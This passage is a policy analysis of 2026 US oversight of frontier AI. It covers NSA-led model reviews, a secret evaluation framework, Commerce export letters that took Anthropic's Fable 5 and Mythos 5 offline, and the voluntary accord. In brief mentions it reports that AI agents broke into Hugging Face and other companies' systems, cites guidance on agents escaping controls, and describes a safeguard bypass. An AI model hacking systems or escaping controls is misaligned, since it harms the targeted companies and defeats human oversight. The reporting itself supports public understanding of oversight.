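The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order sets the administration's cooperation with industry against Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". That phrase fairly describes Biden's reporting requirement, but his testing arrangements were voluntary too.

The NSA is an obvious choice to judge cyber capabilities because it employs many of the government's best hackers and can compare a model with secret attack methods that a civilian office might never see. But the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, that the public cannot comment on the criteria, and that foreign companies may hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency.

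The NSA also wants to use the models it would test. On August 27 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Wanting a model for its own operations gives the agency a reason to examine it closely, but the agency's interests may conflict with the developer's. For example, the NSA could learn of a software flaw through a model and prefer to exploit it rather than have it repaired. The order promises developers confidentiality and limits on use but leaves the terms to the framework.

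The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently while federal agencies still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Adding an assessor would take time and money, but these centers already do classified work and don't depend on the developers for funding.

Commerce kept some influence through export licenses and CAISI's tests. But De Mooy cites a report that, days after the president signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. With the NSA and CISA, it issued voluntary advice on how developers should respond when an AI agent escapes their controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's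 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group that largely supports the order, thought it covered too little. Theo Bearman wanted the government to also consider biological, chemical and nuclear risks and the automation of AI research. He favored longer access to models too, because outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers give them. Joe O'Brien pointed out that companies use their strongest models internally, often long before releasing them, and may never release some. A review that begins shortly before release would miss such models.

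### A framework that nobody outside can read

The framework was due by August 1. A White House official said the administration had met the deadline, but would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House chose to keep the framework itself private, although only the tests and the threshold had to be classified. It was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

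At a meeting on August 4, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The officials did not let anyone photograph or scan it, and companies had to rely largely on memory afterward, according to Mitchell.

The public knows about the framework only from unnamed people who attended such meetings or heard about them. They told Mitchell that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, fewer employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their finished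 form, which makes the results more relevant to the public version but leaves less time to fix any problems.

One source said the definition of a covered model amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". De Mooy argues that officials could publish a simple threshold, as they do for chips, and keep the tests secret. Although companies can design around a published limit, as Nvidia did with its chips for China, a developer that wants to cooperate cannot do so reliably without knowing which models to submit.

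Secrecy may also keep out companies that did not attend the briefings, because they know too little about the terms, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger federal rules, objected that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only technology companies know them. Mitchell found that the framework also has no process for telling the public about accidents with unreleased models. This omission drew more criticism after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July.

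Semafor's *View* partly defends the secrecy. It argues that the science is too young for the tests to offer much proof that a model is safe, and that their main value is in giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it has good reason to keep private. That reasonably defends classified results, but it does not explain why a company should have to remember the submission procedure.

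#### Which companies and models took part

By mid-October the administration had not published a list of participants. In August Kosiba said the NSA was in talks with developers, but he named none and did not indicate whether the process was fully running, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

Individual reviews are better documented. Before the framework existed, the government worked with OpenAI ahead of the July 9 release of GPT-5.6, and Google said on July 21 that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. After the framework was complete, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, according to Al Bayan's *ألتمان*. He stressed that the review was voluntary and called it productive. Astra was a natural candidate for review because it was the first model that OpenAI placed at its highest level of cyber risk.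 None of these accounts covers how long the tests took, what they found, or whether the NSA director formally designated the model.

### Compulsory in practice, or toothless?

Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans," and The Next Web argued that a company in a hurry could opt out. On paper they are right, because a developer can refuse a review without breaking a rule or paying a fine, and one that accepts doesn't have to act on the findings. Chinese developers have little reason to join. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the scheme relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

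The government's goodwill can be worth a great deal to American companies, which is why other critics regard the scheme as licensing in all but name. On June 26 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that events had already proved this. The Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the administration's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, also calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute agrees, and told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than Biden's rules.

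Cooperation alone doesn't prove that companies felt forced. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government tests in 2024, when refusal carried little risk, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before there was any order. Developers also benefit if officials find a dangerous flaw before criminals do. The GPT-5.6 case is stronger evidence of pressure. OpenAI said it limited the release because the administration asked it to, and two weeks earlier Commerce had shown in Anthropic's case what it could do without a company's consent.

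Critics who see the order as a licensing system have the stronger argument in the case of the few American companies with the strongest closed models. These companies sell to the government, need its goodwill on chips and data centers, and have seen it use a supply-chain designation and an export letter against one of them. Smaller developers, and those that publish their weights, face much less pressure to submit their models.

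But even if developers feel unable to refuse a review, it may be ineffective because officials lack the time or expertise to find the problems that matter. The administration has also published no standard against which anyone could check its decisions, so it can hold back a model for reasons unrelated to the tests. Sanders and Thierer could therefore both be right, since the scheme may give officials considerable power over companies while doing little to protect the public.

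## June 2026: an export order takes two Anthropic models offline

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Anthropic described the model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused many cybersecurity requests.

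Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a license. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

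### Three letters in 18 days

Lutnick's first letter reached Anthropic on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required the company to get a license before sending the models to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter. Lutnick set no end date. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

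On June 26 he exempted a list of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models.

| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License for every foreign person | License for every foreign person | Both models offline for all customers |
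| June 26 | No change | No license for listed partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own | Mythos 5 back for selected American organizations |
| June 30 | No license | No license | Fable 5 back worldwide on July 1 |

### Why a ban on foreign nationals stopped Americans too

The EAR generally treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States as a foreign person. Under the deemed-export idea, sharing controlled technology with a foreign person counts as an export. Lutnick applied this idea to the use of a model.

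Under the order, an American working in Seattle could still use Fable 5 without a license, but a Canadian in Toronto, or one on a work visa at the next desk in Seattle, could not. Anthropic could have blocked the Canadian in Toronto by location, but blocking the one in Seattle that way would have blocked the American too. Anthropic had the same problem internally, because the order also covered its foreign employees.

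Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Because criminal penalties were possible, the safest way to comply was to shut out everyone. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic chose how to comply, but it had few alternatives that evening. With a few weeks' notice, it might have asked business customers to certify which employees were American.

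### Amazon's warning and the calls of June 12

The order began with a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and showed how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the administration, according to Reddie. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

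At the House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler would not confirm or deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. According to S&P Global, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns.

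The two sides disagree about what happened on the phone that Friday. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) accused the company of "recklessness", and another source said it had brushed off the first warnings. The official also said Anthropic had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to that source, officials gave no details on the first call and just asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

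David Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, publicly defended the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. The source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, as Bove recounts. Sacks and the source could both be right, because Anthropic could have refused to withdraw the model while offering to fix it.

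They also disagree about how serious the bypass was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the claim. The government did not publish its own evaluation.

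#### Earlier friction over the models

Officials had considered export controls on Anthropic before, because they worried about a South Korean telecommunications company to which it had given an earlier Mythos model. They held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access, according to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*. Another report linked the June order to fears that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this report had only one source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

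Axios reported that the administration had also tried to stop the June release, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. Different offices may have taken different positions. Several sources told Fox Business that officials saw the release as the first test of the June 2 order, which does not provide for the government to approve releases.

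Lutnick signed the letter himself, although a deputy assistant secretary signs the is-informed letters that come from the End-User Review Committee. Fox Business reports that Commerce, Treasury and the White House all thought Anthropic could have avoided the controls, but it does not describe a decision by Trump himself.

### Two legal grounds

One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on was section 1758 of ECRA, on emerging and foundational technologies, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used this power to impose controls.

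The section lets Commerce impose interim controls, including by informing a person that an export needs a license, as Lutnick did. But those controls are for technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process with public comment. BIS's 2018 request for comments on artificial intelligence as a broad category did not identify Fable 5 or models like it. Commerce could argue that an interim power is useless if the full process must come first, but that argument is weaker because Congress did not write an exception for emergencies into the section.

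The second ground was a rule in the EAR on military intelligence. BIS may tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence agency in a country such as China or Russia will use them. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave officials a factual basis for fearing this, given what the models could reportedly do. But it finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require licenses for every foreign person.

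Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that is-informed letters about chips normally concern specific buyers that may be involved in weapons programs. Lutnick's letter covered users in London as well as Moscow. He could argue that a Russian agency might hide behind a British account, but that argument would justify worldwide controls on almost any online service.

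### Is using a hosted model an export?

Both grounds require an export. Fable 5 ran on servers, and customers used it over the internet. They sent questions and received answers, but never received the weights.

Export law is best suited to controlling a model's weights. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights stay on the servers. It would mainly have restricted Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Commerce was also not enforcing 4E091, its own export classification for model weights.

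To cover ordinary users, Commerce had to treat access itself as a "release" of technology. Its past guidance suggests otherwise. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, according to BIS in 2016, merely potential access to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology.

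Commerce's best answer may be distillation. If a Chinese company can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, then access to Fable 5 transfers some of what it can do. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese companies of distillation in February. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but expressly excludes object code, which computers run. BIS does not count sharing object code as a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more.

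Another theory is that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled. The EAR cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks. A detailed answer on how to build such software could therefore be controlled technology, and it plainly reaches the user. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Most of what people asked Fable 5 had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

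Congress's actions also weaken Commerce's position. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is only moderate evidence, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already claims. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence, because they are BIS's own reading and companies had relied on them for years.

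The exemption for published software was a possible defense for Anthropic, but an awkward one. The company would have had to argue both that it had published Fable 5 by offering it to the public and that people with access to it receive nothing that counts as the model.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter. Under the letter's terms, Commerce has a reasonable case for controlling foreign employees' access to the weights but a weak one for controlling customers' use of the model. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in a temporary category of the EAR. Other developers would then know whether their models were covered, but BIS would still need authority over remote access.

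### Could anyone appeal or sue?

Anthropic could have applied for a license, and Lutnick explained how in his letter, but the ordinary review can take 90 days or more. The EAR also let companies appeal many BIS actions to the under secretary, Kessler. He would have been judging an order that his superior had signed, and an appeal does not normally suspend the action.

A lawsuit was possible but difficult, because ECRA exempts BIS from the usual court review of whether an agency acted arbitrarily. A challenger would have to argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court called the second kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

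On June 23, Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the export order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, which it had built on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada.

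A week later, Lutnick withdrew the controls, ending most of what Legion had asked the court to stop. The government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide, but Legion could reply that Commerce had kept the right to impose the controls again.

Anthropic, the company with the most at stake, did not join the suit or bring its own. When asked about the suit, it pointed to a statement thanking the administration for helping resolve the matter quickly. It had good reason to negotiate because it had filed confidentially to go public and a court case might have taken months. Nvidia and AMD had similarly accepted the 15% charge instead of challenging it.

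### The House letter of June 18

Democratic Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to Lutnick on June 18. They asked 12 questions in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and wanted answers by June 26.

The members asked which laws Commerce relied on and whether it had completed the interagency and public steps that section 1758 requires. They asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and the names of the offices and outside evaluators involved. They also asked whether other available models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them by the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem first. Finally, they asked who in the administration could restore access.

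On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic to exempt the trusted partners. Congress got the closest thing to a public answer at the July 14 hearing, where Kessler defended the lack of an interagency review and left the technical assessment to CAISI. His testimony answered the question about process but not the questions about evidence or equal treatment.

Other members were cautious. Senator Angus King, an independent, told CyberScoop (*Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*, 2026) that he was skeptical because of the administration's known "antipathy to this company". Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of House Homeland Security, said it was right to treat advanced cyber capabilities as a security issue but warned against disadvantaging American companies and allies. Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on military cybersecurity, had not been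 briefed and withheld judgment. Congress was asking for an explanation after the decision had been made, and it had no vote that could stop the order.

### What Anthropic agreed to

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick tied the end of the controls to three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

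Anthropic described its own commitments in more detail on June 30:

1. It would give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
2. It would quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its threat intelligence reports before publication.
3. It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
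4. It would work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

The company said this list combined existing work with new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the order added. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also wrongly blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, the case for the original order looks weaker, but the only account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic.

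Anthropic also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a bypass is. One test would be how much the bypass adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools. That question was the main factual dispute in June, and the company and the government had no agreed standard for settling it.

After June 30 Anthropic could still formally decline to cooperate on a future release, but Commerce had reserved the power to take its current models offline again. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

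### Allies lose access

The order made no exception for allies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the two models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported uncertainty among allies whose cyber capabilities had suffered.

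Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers said Washington had a "kill switch" and the European Union needed its own AI. Microsoft's president had made a similar complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule a year earlier. The June shutdown was shorter than the diffusion rule's planned limits, but it came without warning and cut off services already in use.

American organizations also got Mythos 5 back first. On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for international partners. So a foreign hospital or power company that used the model to find its own weaknesses waited longer than an American one, regardless of its government's relations with Washington.

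### Emergency measure or arbitrary order

Supporters of the order can argue that waiting was risky. Anthropic had said that hundreds of millions of people could use the model. If the safeguards had failed, some of those users could have gained abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few trusted partners. Commerce could not have written a public rule in time, and BIS uses is-informed letters for urgent cases. Amazon was a credible source because it would lose money if Anthropic suffered, although it also develops its own AI models.

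In an essay published days before the order, Amodei had also argued that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment shows unacceptable risks. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that cybersecurity was one of the four risks he listed and that Amazon's report was arguably a third-party assessment. But Amodei had asked for protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic said the order did not follow a transparent process based on technical facts.

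The scope of the order is hard to defend even if the danger was real. Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, and only selected partners could use it, so the finding was weak evidence of the risk from that model. Lutnick also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped with the repair. He exempted them from the Mythos 5 restrictions two weeks later and could have included a similar exemption in the first letter.

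AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, saying it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. Defenders lost a tool for finding flaws, while attackers could still use other models. This objection depends partly on Anthropic's claim that these other models were just as capable at the tasks in Amazon's report.

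Those who suspect retaliation point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. On August 27 a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and wrote that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government did not plan to place similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

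But the judge was ruling on a different department's decision, and other facts make revenge a less likely motive. Officials had worried about foreign access to Mythos before June, they lifted the controls after 18 days, and they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 as well. The evidence that the order was arbitrary is stronger than the evidence that it was retaliatory. Lutnick applied no published standard, did not detail his concern in his letter to Anthropic, and restricted far more people than the stated risk required. The need to act quickly on the evening of June 12 could excuse some of this, but not the thin answers that Kessler gave Congress a month later.

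## July to October 2026: access lists, a voluntary accord and a new task force

While Anthropic's two models were offline in June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of its newest model, GPT-5.6. Commerce had used an export-control letter to restrict Anthropic, but OpenAI agreed to the delay without one. On June 26, OpenAI announced that only "trusted partners" would get the model at first, and the broad release followed on July 9.

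David Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned against restricting access to the best American models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes him recalling that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the AI race by being "pro-innovation". "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," Sacks wrote.

### Who chose the partners

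Until that summer, developers picked their own early users. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. On July 17, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were now deciding which organizations could use new frontier models, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of the sources said developers would need explicit government approval for the partners in future rollouts.

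A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases, that any testing is voluntary, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Under the June 2 order, a developer that joins the voluntary framework chooses its trusted partners together with the government, so officials could insist on their choice of partners and still truthfully say that they don't approve releases. But the official's statement about scope doesn't fit what happened in June. The scope of a release includes who gets the model, and OpenAI narrowed that group for GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to a list of American organizations.

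The evidence for a lasting approval system is weaker. CNBC's sources were anonymous, and the remark about explicit approval came from one person describing future releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* presented it as an existing rule, under which the partner lists "now require government approval", but the June 2 order contains no such rule.

On the day CNBC published its report, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote. He argues that American limits achieve little if Chinese developers offer equally good models to anyone. Whether he is right depends on what officials want to control. CNBC compared the models' general performance, so its report does not show whether Kimi K3 was as good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

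### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

One of CNBC's sources said the White House would approve companies for access through a new cybersecurity clearinghouse, but the administration describes the clearinghouse as a place to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The June 2 order gave Treasury 30 days to form it. The White House launched it on July 14, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle.

Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department lead Gold Eagle, which companies join voluntarily (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*). The White House would not name the members, describing them only as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026). SC Media expected Anthropic to take part because the company had promised officials early access to its threat-intelligence reports (*White House launches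 AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

AI models can find software flaws faster than people can sort and fix them. Suppose three banks use AI to scan the same open-source program, and each reports the same flaw. The program's volunteer maintainers would have to read three reports, check whether the flaw is real and write a fix. Gold Eagle's organizers want to check the reports centrally, remove duplicates, and have engineers from government and industry decide which flaws to fix first.

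By August, CISA and Treasury had launched part of this: software that receives vulnerability reports, validates them and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Reports that meet CISA's standards then become cases in VINCE, the platform it already used to tell software makers about flaws. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute provides that platform.

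Gold Eagle gives officials no power to make a company fix its software. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the reports, which would be valuable to attackers. Companies also had reason to worry about liability, because the 2015 law that protects those that share information about cyber threats was then due to expire on September 30, 2026. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, although they thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

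None of these functions involves choosing who may use a new model, and National Law Review treats Gold Eagle as separate from the framework for reviewing models. But Treasury, CISA and the NSA, which is part of Defense, also share responsibility for that framework. The same officials could therefore discuss both with the same companies, which may be what CNBC's source was referring to.

### GPT-6 Astra

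In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated at its highest level of cyber risk, and restricted the model's strongest cyber functions. If the government had been deciding who could use new models, it would have had more reason to intervene in this release than in that of GPT-5.6.

The administration reviewed Astra before its release, though Altman called the review voluntary. From the public evidence, OpenAI appears to have decided when to release Astra and which cyber functions to restrict. It is not publicly known which agency did most of the testing, or whether officials suggested any of the restrictions.

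| Model | What the government did | Legal form | Who limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Required a license for every foreign national | Export-control letter | Commerce |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | Asked for a delay in the broad release | Request | OpenAI, because the administration asked |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Reviewed the model before release | Voluntary review | OpenAI, on the public evidence |

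Astra's release partly supports the White House's statement that companies decide. By September OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic, and it may have chosen limits that it expected officials to want. It also had its own reasons for caution, since criminals could misuse the model and OpenAI would get the blame. Outsiders can't tell from the release alone how much each of these influenced OpenAI.

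### The accord of September 29

On September 29, Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders at the White House. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Trump signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

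Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and AMD chief executive Lisa Su were among the guests who did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The signatories committed their companies to four layers of checks, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, looking for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that hack into systems on their own. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the findings and make sure that the problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

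Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor, and two auditors might judge similar models by different standards. None of the four layers requires a company to show the findings to the government or the public, or to hold back a model that fails.

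The accord's design resembles the American rules for company accounts, which require listed companies to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have independent directors oversee the audit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish a listed company that neglects these duties, but the accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

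The promises may still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a company advertised an outside audit that never took place, the FTC might have a case. Its case would be much weaker against a company that openly withdrew from the accord.

### The renaming order

The same day, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Agencies do not have to change older regulations or contracts.

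The order also gives "Super Intelligence" the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. So the new name does not extend any rule to more models or companies. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a definition that Congress could write into law. Existing laws still refer to artificial intelligence, and only Congress can change the term in them.

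Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* links the new name to the technology's unpopularity. Trump himself explained the name by saying that the technology is powerful and that there is nothing artificial about it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

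None of the four leaders comes from Commerce, the department that took Anthropic's models offline. Other members include Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. News reports did not name Lutnick as a member, but they did not give full lists.

Clayton's appointment continues the shift toward the intelligence agencies that began when the June order gave the NSA director a central role. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a *Washington Post* report that these agencies had sought a larger part in evaluating advanced models. Clayton had become intelligence director only on August 3. He is a lawyer who ran the SEC during Trump's first term, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He expects AI oversight to develop through dialogue with companies, and he has pointed to the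 risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve. Unlike the task force, both agencies have statutory power to enforce their rules.

The task force can study and recommend, but Commerce keeps its licensing powers. Under its charter, the task force treats industry as the main manager of AI risks. It will review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents and recommend better responses "under existing authorities", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* article. Its report must also address civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation. The task force has 120 days to finish, so its deadline would be February 1, 2027, if the period began with Trump's announcement. The White House can extend its work or move its functions to an agency.

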